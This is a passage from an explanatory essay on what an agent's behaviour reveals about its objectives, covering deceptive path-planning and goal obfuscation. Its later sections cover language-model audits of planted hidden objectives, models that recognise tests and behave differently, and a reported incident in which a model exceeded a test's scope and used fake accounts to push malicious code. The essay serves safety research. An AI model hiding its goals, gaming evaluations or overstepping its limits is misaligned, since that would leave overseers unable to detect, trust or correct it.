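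2. Discard every inequality that follows from the others.
3. For each possible demonstration, list the remaining inequalities that it would establish.
4. Pick the demonstration that establishes the most, then the one that adds the most to it, and so on until none are missing.

This turns teaching into the set cover problem, which is to find the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list. Finding the exact minimum can be very slow, so the last step finds a good approximation. By a standard result, demonstrations picked this way establish at least 63% as many inequalities as the best possible set of the same size.

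Brown and Niekum's smallest example is a grid of six cells, one grey and five white. The agent wants to reach the top left corner, and the grey cell lies between that corner and the top right one. Two inequalities define the feasible set. White cells cannot have a positive reward, and the grey cell must be at least 2.5 times as bad as a white one, or the agent would not go round it. One demonstration from the top right corner establishes both inequalities. A demonstration from elsewhere can be consistent with all cells being equally bad.

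On random grids of 81 cells with eight features, the method chose about 17 state-action pairs on average. A learner that saw them chose the wrong action in 0.7% of cells, compared with 10.1% after about 18 pairs picked at random. The experiment did not measure how many random pairs it would take to match the teacher. When the method kept the redundant inequalities, it chose 67 pairs and did no better in practice. Even the best teaching leaves the learner with the whole feasible set, which left at least 96 bits hidden in the earlier 16-cell grid.

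A learner that knows it has a teacher can also draw conclusions from what the teacher leaves out. Brown and Niekum's second algorithm favours rewards under which the demonstrations are informative as well as optimal. In a simulated ball-sorting task, it needed fewer demonstrations than a standard method. They cite experiments in which people performed a task differently when teaching it than when simply doing it, so an observer who mistakes one for the other assumes the wrong planner.

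Robots that work beside people have a similar reason to make their goals obvious. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguish predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. The two can conflict. If two objects stand close together and a robot arm reaches straight for one of them, its motion is predictable, but for much of the way an observer can't tell which object it is reaching for. Swinging wide of the other object makes the goal clear sooner, but the motion is less predictable.

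Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, model an observer who gives each goal a probability that falls exponentially with how much movement the path so far would have wasted on the way to it. If waste is counted in moves, a first step to the left in the five-by-five room wastes nothing on the way to the left corner and two moves on the way to the right one. The odds are therefore e², or about seven to one, in favour of the left. A path's legibility score is the average probability that this observer gives to the true goal along the way, with more weight on the early part. When the robot maximized this score, it exaggerated its movements without being told to.

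Dragan and Srinivasa tested the idea on 432 people recruited online. Some watched a video of a reach and stopped it when they thought they knew the goal. They scored 6.75 for legible motion and 5.73 for predictable motion on a scale that combined speed and accuracy, where random guessing would have scored 2.5. Other participants rated how closely the motion matched what they had expected. The predictable motion, a direct reach, matched better for a moving dot and for a human arm, but not for a two-armed robot. When the researchers asked five more people what they expected of that robot, each described a different movement. An agent that is trying to reveal its goal therefore has to know what planner its observer assumes it uses.

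Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, found that exaggerating a motion made it more legible only up to a limit on how unexpected the motion could be. Beyond that limit, people became less confident that they knew the goal. Some observers start to suspect that the robot is malfunctioning or that its goal is neither object, possibilities the model did not include.

### How long any agent can stay ambiguous

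An observer who does not know the agent's motive may want one number that covers all three motives. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014), in *Goal Recognition Design*, define the worst-case distinctiveness of an environment as the length of the longest sequence of actions that could begin optimal paths to two different goals on a list of candidates. They prove that if an observer has seen more actions than this, at most one goal on the list is still possible. If no goal on the list is possible, either the agent is not optimal or its goal was not on the list.

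The five-by-five room is modelled on their example of an airport with two departure gates. Its worst-case distinctiveness is 4, because an agent can take four steps up before it has to turn towards its gate. By the fifth move, every optimal agent has revealed its goal, even if it was trying to hide it.

This number is a worst-case counterpart of the unicity distance. Shannon's figure is an average over keys and messages, so it depends on their probabilities, whereas worst-case distinctiveness depends only on the environment and the list of goals. It would still be 4 if the observer were already 99% sure that the goal was the left corner. It is also always finite, because it cannot exceed the distance to the second most distant goal. That guarantee requires each goal to be a place where the agent has to end up, and reward functions in general don't specify such a place.

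Keren and colleagues use the measure to redesign environments. A barrier directly in front of the starting tile forces the agent to go left or right first. This reduces the distinctiveness from 4 to 0 without lengthening either route, so even the secretive agent reveals its goal with its first move.

The improvement depends on the agent being optimal. Keren and colleagues show in the later paper that if agents may waste up to two steps, the distinctiveness of the open room rises to 6. An agent can go up to the far wall, take one step left and one step back, and still reach either corner within its allowance. The single barrier no longer helps, but three barriers bring the figure back to 0. With one barrier and no sensors near the start, even an optimal agent can take one unseen step before its goal becomes clear. A sensor on the right-hand side fixes this, because if it detects nothing, the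 agent must have gone left.

When actions have random outcomes, the corresponding measure is the largest expected number of actions an agent can take while its goal remains ambiguous. In *New metrics and algorithms for stochastic goal recognition design problems*, Wayllace, Hou and Yeoh (2017) point out that an earlier formal definition did not match this idea.

In the worst case, an observer may need to see many more actions than the number of bits needed to identify the goal. *Topology of Privacy* (2017) considers an observer who learns an agent's strategy one action at a time. If the agent can reach every state from every other state, it can disclose its actions in an order that rules out only one possible goal each time. With 16 equally likely goals, identifying the right one takes 4 bits of information. After the agent has disclosed eight of the 15 actions in its strategy, eight goals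 are still possible, so the observer still lacks 3 bits.

### What secrecy costs

The secretive agent could go straight up without lengthening its route only because the two shortest routes overlapped. Hiding the goal for longer usually means taking a worse route. In *Deceptive Path-Planning* (2017), Masters and Sardina distinguish two kinds of deception, hiding the real goal and showing a false one. They call a step deceptive if the observer considers some other goal at least as likely as the real one. Their observer, much like Dragan and Srinivasa's, judges each goal by how far out of the way the agent's current position is for reaching that goal.

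No route can stay deceptive all the way to the goal. If a is the distance from the start to the real goal, b the distance from the start to the false one, and c the distance between the two, the last deceptive point cannot be closer to the real goal than

(c + a − b)/2.

With several false goals, the smallest of these values applies. In the room, a and b are 6 and c is 4, so every step within two moves of the corner reveals the goal. The secretive agent turned two moves from the corner.

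Masters and Sardina measured how much deception lengthens a route, using 50 routes across video-game maps, each with three false goals. The shortest routes had an average length of 215.9. Routes that stayed deceptive for as long as possible averaged 248.7, or 15% more, and routes that went by way of a false goal averaged 375.2, or 74% more. Even on 40% of the shortest routes, a false goal still looked at least as likely as the real one halfway to the point where deception becomes impossible.

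These results assume a naive observer, who does not expect deception, whereas Shannon's cryptanalyst knows the system. If an agent always sets off towards the wrong corner, an observer who knows this habit can infer its goal from the first step, just as the contrary diner revealed a taste by avoiding it. Walking up the middle reveals nothing to either observer, because the agent does the same whatever its goal.

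An agent that hides its goal completely must act the same way whatever the goal is, so on average it can do no better than an agent that does not know its own goal. Suppose the agent only has to pass through the corner it wants. If it always visits the left corner and then the right one, it never reveals which it wanted. It reaches the left corner after six moves and the right one after ten, so on average it takes two more moves than necessary. With k equally plausible goals, an agent that passes through all of them leaves the observer a one in k chance of guessing correctly, but takes time roughly proportional to k.

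*Anonymous Stochastic Routing* (2019) proves a similar law for several kinds of network, in which the agent's moves may go astray. The agent can keep the probability that an observer predicts its goal to the order of

1 / (delay − cost of uncertainty),

where the cost of uncertainty grows with the unreliability of the moves but not with the delay. Each further bit of uncertainty that the agent wants to preserve therefore about doubles the time it has to spend. Some agents have little time or freedom to spare. *Quantifying Trade-Offs Between Stability and Goal-Obfuscation* (2026) studies one that must arrive by a deadline and stay within a set distance of the course that its secret goal implies.

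Hiding its goal can help an agent win, even if it has to take a longer route. In a second game that Strouse and colleagues designed, two agents race to one of two doors, and only one of them knows which door is right. That agent can collect a key that fits the right door or make a detour for a master key that fits both. When trained to hide its goal, it took the detour from about half of its starting positions. Its rival then won or drew well under half of the races, compared with almost all of them without that training.

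Adding randomness is a less effective way to keep a reward private. In *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) give the example of forest rangers whose patrols might show poachers where the animals are. One existing method makes the rangers' policy as random as possible while guaranteeing a minimum expected reward. Chirra and colleagues prove that an observer who learns this policy exactly can still recover a reward that ranks all policies in the true order. This holds whenever the guaranteed minimum is higher than what purely random behaviour would earn.

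This is because the most random policy that guarantees a minimum reward is also the best policy for an agent that values both randomness and a scaled version of the true reward. Changing the minimum changes only the scale. Cao and colleagues studied this kind of agent, and an observer can infer from its action probabilities how much better one course of action is than another.

Randomness slows the observer down, as it did with the diner who often picked the wrong dish, but under this method the ranking would stay hidden permanently only if the patrols were purely random.

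### Differences that need no hiding

The secretive agent in the room eventually had to turn, because its two possible goals call for different moves. Suppose the room also has a third exit, which the observer always keeps shut. Two possible reward functions are identical except that one gives this exit no value and the other gives it far more value than either corner. If nothing the agent does in the room affects its chances of using the exit later, it has no reason to move differently under the two reward functions. An agent that wants to conceal its interest in the exit can therefore do so without giving up any reward, and an agent that ignores the observer conceals it just as well.

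In general, if two rewards lead to the same action probabilities in every state of every environment the observer can create, the leakage about which one is true is zero. As with the sign-flipped twins, no record of behaviour changes the odds between them, even if the observer uses earlier results to choose each new environment. Strouse and colleagues likewise note that when the leakage about a goal is zero, nobody can guess the goal from the agent's actions better than chance.

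An agent that wants to be understood may be able to signal its reward through its choice between equally good moves. For instance, it could start to the left only if it values the third exit. The action probabilities under the two rewards would then differ, but the observer can learn from the difference only if it knows the code.

Without such a signal, the observer has to open the exit. That fails if the agent can tell a test from a real opportunity, as language models sometimes can. The observer then can't learn how much the agent values the exit, just as a codebreaker can't learn how a cipher encodes Q when no message contains a Q.

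## A large language model: what its outputs reveal about its objectives

A chatbot begins as a language model that predicts text. Its developers then usually train it further by rewarding the kinds of answers people prefer. The prompt is the state, and the completion, the text the model writes in reply, is the action. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) treats each exchange as a decision problem with a single step, so the model's reply doesn't affect which prompt comes next.

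### Comparing two answers

People find it hard to give an answer a score but fairly easy to say which of two answers is better. The Bradley-Terry model turns such comparisons into rewards. If R(p,a) is the reward for completion a to prompt p, the probability that a person prefers a to b is

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(p,a) − R(p,b)])).

Under the softmax agent's rule for a choice between two options, a person comparing two answers picks the better one 75% of the time when its reward is higher by 1.1, and 90% of the time when it is higher by 2.2.

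The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 5 to the reward of every answer to one prompt and subtracting 3 from the reward of every answer to another doesn't change any comparison between answers to the same prompt. Someone who only compares recipes with other recipes and poems with other poems doesn't reveal whether they value a good recipe more than a good poem. The unit of reward is also arbitrary unless the observer knows how noisy the judgements are.

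### What the trained model's probabilities determine

Training a model to maximize this reward alone can push it into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the form that Bou and colleagues use, training maximizes

E[R(p,o)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model, and o is a completion. The KL term is the average of log(π(o|p)/π_ref(o|p)) over the completions that π writes, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

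A few lines of algebra show which policy is best. For each prompt, define

π*(o|p) = π_ref(o|p) exp(R(p,o)/β) / Z(p),

where Z(p) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for R and substituting it into the objective gives

β log Z(p) − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the best policy. An observer who assumes that training reached it can run the calculation backwards:

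R(p,o) = β log[π(o|p)/π_ref(o|p)] + β log Z(p).

The last term is one unknown number for each prompt. The observer cannot calculate Z(p) without already knowing the rewards, and any other number in the term's place would fit both the comparisons and the trained model equally well. The term is the free function of the state from potential shaping, in a problem with no next state.

The starting model matters just as much. Suppose a model that reviews essays flatters the writer 80% of the time and is frank the other 20%. If it flattered 40% of the time before training, the odds of flattery have risen from 2/3 to 4, so the reward for flattery exceeded the reward for frankness by β log 6, or about 1.8β. But if it flattered 90% of the time before training, the odds have fallen from 9 to 4, so training rewarded frankness more than flattery. The trained model behaves the same way on this prompt in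 both cases, even though training favoured opposite behaviours. Developers have the starting model, but people outside the company often don't, and without it they can't tell whether training created a habit or only partly removed it.

The unknown number for each prompt does not matter in a single exchange, because the model cannot choose its prompt. But an agent working through a long task influences what it reads next. To predict from a recovered reward whether such an agent would steer towards some situations and away from others, one has to assume values for these numbers.

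### Two meanings of the hidden objective

Which objective is hidden depends on who is asking and why. One candidate is the reward function used in training, which the developers already know. The other is whatever objective the model has come to pursue, which is not recorded in any file and is what a safety auditor wants to know.

The two can differ for several reasons. Training covers a finite set of prompts, and many objectives may agree on all of them, as when the agent in the maze always passed square y on its way to x. Training may also stop short of the best policy, and the formula then gives a reward that would explain the model's behaviour rather than the one the developers used. The model also learned much from predicting text before it received any reward, and a reward function may not describe what it learned well.

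There is therefore no agreed value for H(R). The following figures are purely illustrative and assume that the better of two answers is chosen 75% of the time, so each comparison reveals at most 0.19 bits.

| Assumption about what is hidden | H(R) | H(R)/D |
|---|---|---|
| One of 14 listed objectives, equally likely | 3.8 bits | 21 comparisons |
| Weights for 2,000 known features, 8 bits each | 16,000 bits | 85,000 comparisons |
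| A network with a billion parameters, 32 bits each | 32 billion bits | 170 billion comparisons |

The same record of behaviour could be more than enough to identify the reward function under the first assumption but far too little under the third. Nobody knows which assumption is closest to the truth for a real model, because the first two require a list that nobody has, and the third separately counts many settings that compute the same function.

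With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10⁸⁰ strings of 20 words, so an observer sees a negligible fraction of the possible states and has to assume something about how rewards on different prompts are related. An observer who can read the probabilities in both models can calculate the reward difference between any single pair of completions exactly, up to the factor β. What the observer can infer from this about other prompts depends entirely on which features they assume determine the reward.

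### Recovering an objective that the researchers chose

Several experiments have tested inverse reinforcement learning on language models by training a model on a known reward and then trying to infer that reward from what the model writes. In *Insights from the Inverse* (2024), Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier to supply the reward. They then fitted a new reward, a weighted sum of the model's internal features, so that non-toxic text scored higher than toxic text.

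The reward recovered from the smaller model correctly classified 84% of 500 test sentences, half of them toxic, and the reward recovered from the larger model correctly classified 89%. When the original training had gone badly, accuracy for the smaller model was about 50%, no better than guessing. Joselowitz and colleagues also used the recovered rewards to retrain the models from their starting point. The smaller model's share of toxic completions fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with a fall to 6.7% with the original reward. For the larger model, both rewards reduced the share only slightly, from 23.7% to about 22%.

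These results show that a reward can be good enough to reproduce a behaviour. They are weaker evidence that anyone could discover an unknown objective, because the researchers already knew the objective was about toxicity and fitted the reward to toxic and non-toxic examples. The recovered rewards agreed with the test labels slightly more often than the classifier did. An exact copy of the classifier would have repeated its mistakes, so agreement with the labels does not measure how closely the recovered rewards match the training reward.

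The experiment also produced spurious rewards. Joselowitz and colleagues saved a reward after each of 60 rounds of fitting. Eight of these rewards classified the sentences about equally well but for different reasons, some mainly by punishing toxic text and others mainly by rewarding harmless text. The researchers regard this variety as a strength because a developer can choose the version that suits the task. But an auditor who wants to know what the original developer rewarded faces the familiar problem that the data do not settle which version to choose.

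Bou and colleagues, a team that overlaps with the first, replaced the single best reward with a probability distribution over rewards. Their data are pairs of completions to the same prompt, one from the trained model and one from a baseline model, and they treat each pair as a Bradley-Terry comparison that the trained model's completion won. There is a better justification for this than may appear. Suppose the baseline is the starting model, and an observer sees completions a and b without knowing which model wrote which. The odds that the trained model wrote a are

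[π(a|p)/π_ref(a|p)] / [π(b|p)/π_ref(b|p)] = exp([R(p,a) − R(p,b)]/β).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with rewards in units of β. The method therefore estimates the part of the reward that the trained policy reveals, if training reached its optimum and the features are rich enough. It removes the unknown number for each prompt by assuming that the reward depends only on the completion.

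The same formula explains why accuracy has a ceiling. If the trained model and the baseline often write similar answers, even the exact reward would get many pairs wrong. On a test of helpfulness, the recovered reward picked the right completion in about 73% of pairs, both for a model with one billion parameters and for one with eight billion.

Bou and colleagues fed in the data in five rounds and found that the distribution over rewards narrowed each time. They report that the logarithm of its spread was −897 with five rounds, compared with −196 with a single round, or about 500 fewer bits of uncertainty. They interpret the narrowing as a reduction in non-identifiability, but in Koopmans's terms most of it reduces the other problem, the shortage of data. A distribution over a fixed set of features can become very narrow around the wrong reward, as happened when the true reward was missing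 from the list. Exact Bayesian updating also gives the same answer whether the data arrive in one batch or five. Any difference between two runs on the same data would come from the approximation, which treats the weights as independent and tends to make the distribution too narrow.

Bou and colleagues' practical test is more persuasive. Training a fresh model on the reward from the first round produced broken text that avoided toxic words by going off topic. Training on the rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as training on the original reward. The method's uncertainty was also higher for text unlike its training data, so an auditor could use it to identify where the inferred reward was unreliable. They acknowledge that a weighted sum of fixed features is too simple for complex behaviour and that weak features can hide the objective.

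### Utilities fitted to stated choices

Another approach is to ask the model what it prefers. *Utility Engineering* (2025) gives models choices between outcomes and tests whether their answers fit a single utility function, which assigns each outcome a score that predicts the model's choices. It reports that the answers become more coherent as models become more capable, and interprets this as a sign of emerging value systems.

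Coherence is informative because a model's answers could have been inconsistent. If a model answered at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. A strict ranking of 100 outcomes holds at most 525 bits, while answers to the 4,950 possible pairs could hold up to 4,950 bits if they were unrelated. Because of this redundancy, an observer can fit the utilities to some of the pairs and check them on the rest. A cryptanalyst uses the same kind of redundancy to reject a wrong key.

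A model could give coherent answers about outcomes by imitating a coherent person, and its answers might change with the wording of the question or the order of the options. The utilities fitted to those answers would describe the model's objectives only if they stayed the same when the questions were reworded and also predicted what the model did when carrying out a task, since answering questions is only one kind of output. The utilities also cover only the outcomes on the researchers' list.

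### Looking for an objective that someone else planted

An audit is closer to the real problem, because the auditors don't know what they are looking for. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward and hide this, then challenged four teams to find the hidden objective. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In another audit, auditors who could only converse with the models failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

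A human team can play each game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI investigator and built 56 models for it to examine. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic. Some of the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. Further training taught them not to confess. The investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses in each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

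| What the investigator could use besides chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Results of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Many forced openings to the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Many messages that the model wrote in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Many continuations of plain text, outside any conversation | 58.0% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

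Someone who had the list of 14 behaviours and named ten at random would have included the right one 71% of the time, more often than the investigator did with its best tool. Most of the difficulty is therefore in thinking of the right hypothesis. Sheshadri and colleagues reach the same conclusion from individual runs in which the investigator had relevant evidence but did not understand it. In a model that cheated on programming tests, one tool found features connected with programming competitions, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. A real auditor, unlike Shannon's cryptanalyst, can have enough data to identify the behaviour and still miss it.

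The survey *AI Deception* (2025) lists training data, behaviour and internal workings as three sources of evidence for auditing a model. *AuditBench* shows that these overlap, since its best behavioural tools worked partly by making the model reproduce material like its training data. When asked to write the user's message, the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers invented users who said they worked there. With this clue, the investigator identified the favouritism in 29 of 32 runs on the two versions with weaker training against confession. It rarely did so through chat alone, and a chat that didn't mention Anthropic would never have triggered the behaviour.

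Tools that read or alter the model's internal activity raised the success rate from 40% to 47% on average for models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession. They lowered it by nearly four percentage points for those with the stronger training, often because noisy readings misled the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite work by Minder and colleagues, who compared internal activity before and after fine-tuning and inferred the subject of the training much more accurately than prompting allowed. Like the formula for the reward, that method requires the starting model.

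It is unclear how far these numbers apply to real models. The researchers planted each behaviour with a little extra training, which may leave clearer traces than an objective that develops throughout training. The investigator was also a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable ones may need less help with the tools.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives an auditor another kind of behaviour to examine. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in medical models and measured how often each model's written reasoning mentioned its bias when the bias had decided the answer. This rate correlated at 0.79 with the success of audits that used behaviour alone. Such audits work best when the model states its bias, which is like finding part of the key written beside the ciphertext. They would be much less effective against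 a model that left the bias out of its reasoning.

### When the model recognises the test

Every calculation so far assumes that the recorded behaviour comes from the same policy as the behaviour the observer cares about. If a model can distinguish tests from other situations and behaves differently in them, tests sample only one of its two policies. More tests then determine that policy more exactly but reveal nothing about the other. This can happen without any intent to conceal, since the model could have learned to give certain answers in situations that look like tests.

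To see how the data requirement grows, suppose a model does something harmful in 1% of the situations it classifies as real and never when it detects a test.

| Share of tests it recognises | Harmful acts seen in tests | Tests for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 300 |
| 50% | 0.5% | 600 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 99% | 0.01% | 30,000 |
| All | None | No number is enough |

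The required number is finite in every row except the last. But to convert the rate of misbehaviour seen in tests into the real rate, the observer needs to know how often the model recognises tests. A rate of 0.1% in tests might mean that the model misbehaves in 0.1% of real situations and recognises no tests, or that it misbehaves in 10% and recognises 99 tests out of 100.

Measurements of test recognition have begun to appear, but they don't yet show how much recognition changes a model's behaviour. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity to look for signs that it treated a situation as a test and let this shape a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of audit transcripts showed such signs, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Anthropic models.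 The post mainly criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. That estimate matters because recognition doesn't weaken the evidence if the model would choose the same action without it.

A dispute in October 2026 illustrates this gap. The UK AI Security Institute had set Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the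 institute disagree about whether the reason was improved training or recognition of the test. Both explanations predict the same good behaviour in the same tests, so repeating those tests cannot show which is correct. Evidence from real use could help distinguish them, as could an experiment that changed whether the model believed it was being tested but kept the task the same.

This doubt also affects how far safety assessments can be relied on. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems would try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. In March 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus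 4.6. Its main disagreement was that the model's recognition of tests might weaken the company's assessment.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. It gives four reasons for thinking that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is very unlikely. Three concern experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to be adversarial, and the way the company trained the current models. Only the fourth is the assessment of the models themselves. In Bayesian terms, the first three mostly support a low prior probability of such misalignment, and the fourth supplies the observations.

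Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They described their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

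That last doubt determines how much evidence of safety a reassuring result provides. Suppose an assessment gives a reassuring result for 95% of safe models and 80% of unsafe ones. A reassuring result then multiplies the odds of safety by only 1.19, which would raise a probability of 50% to 54%. Repeating the assessment adds little if the same blind spot causes every miss. The argument from limited capabilities avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on knowing what the model is pursuing, but it gets weaker as models become more capable.
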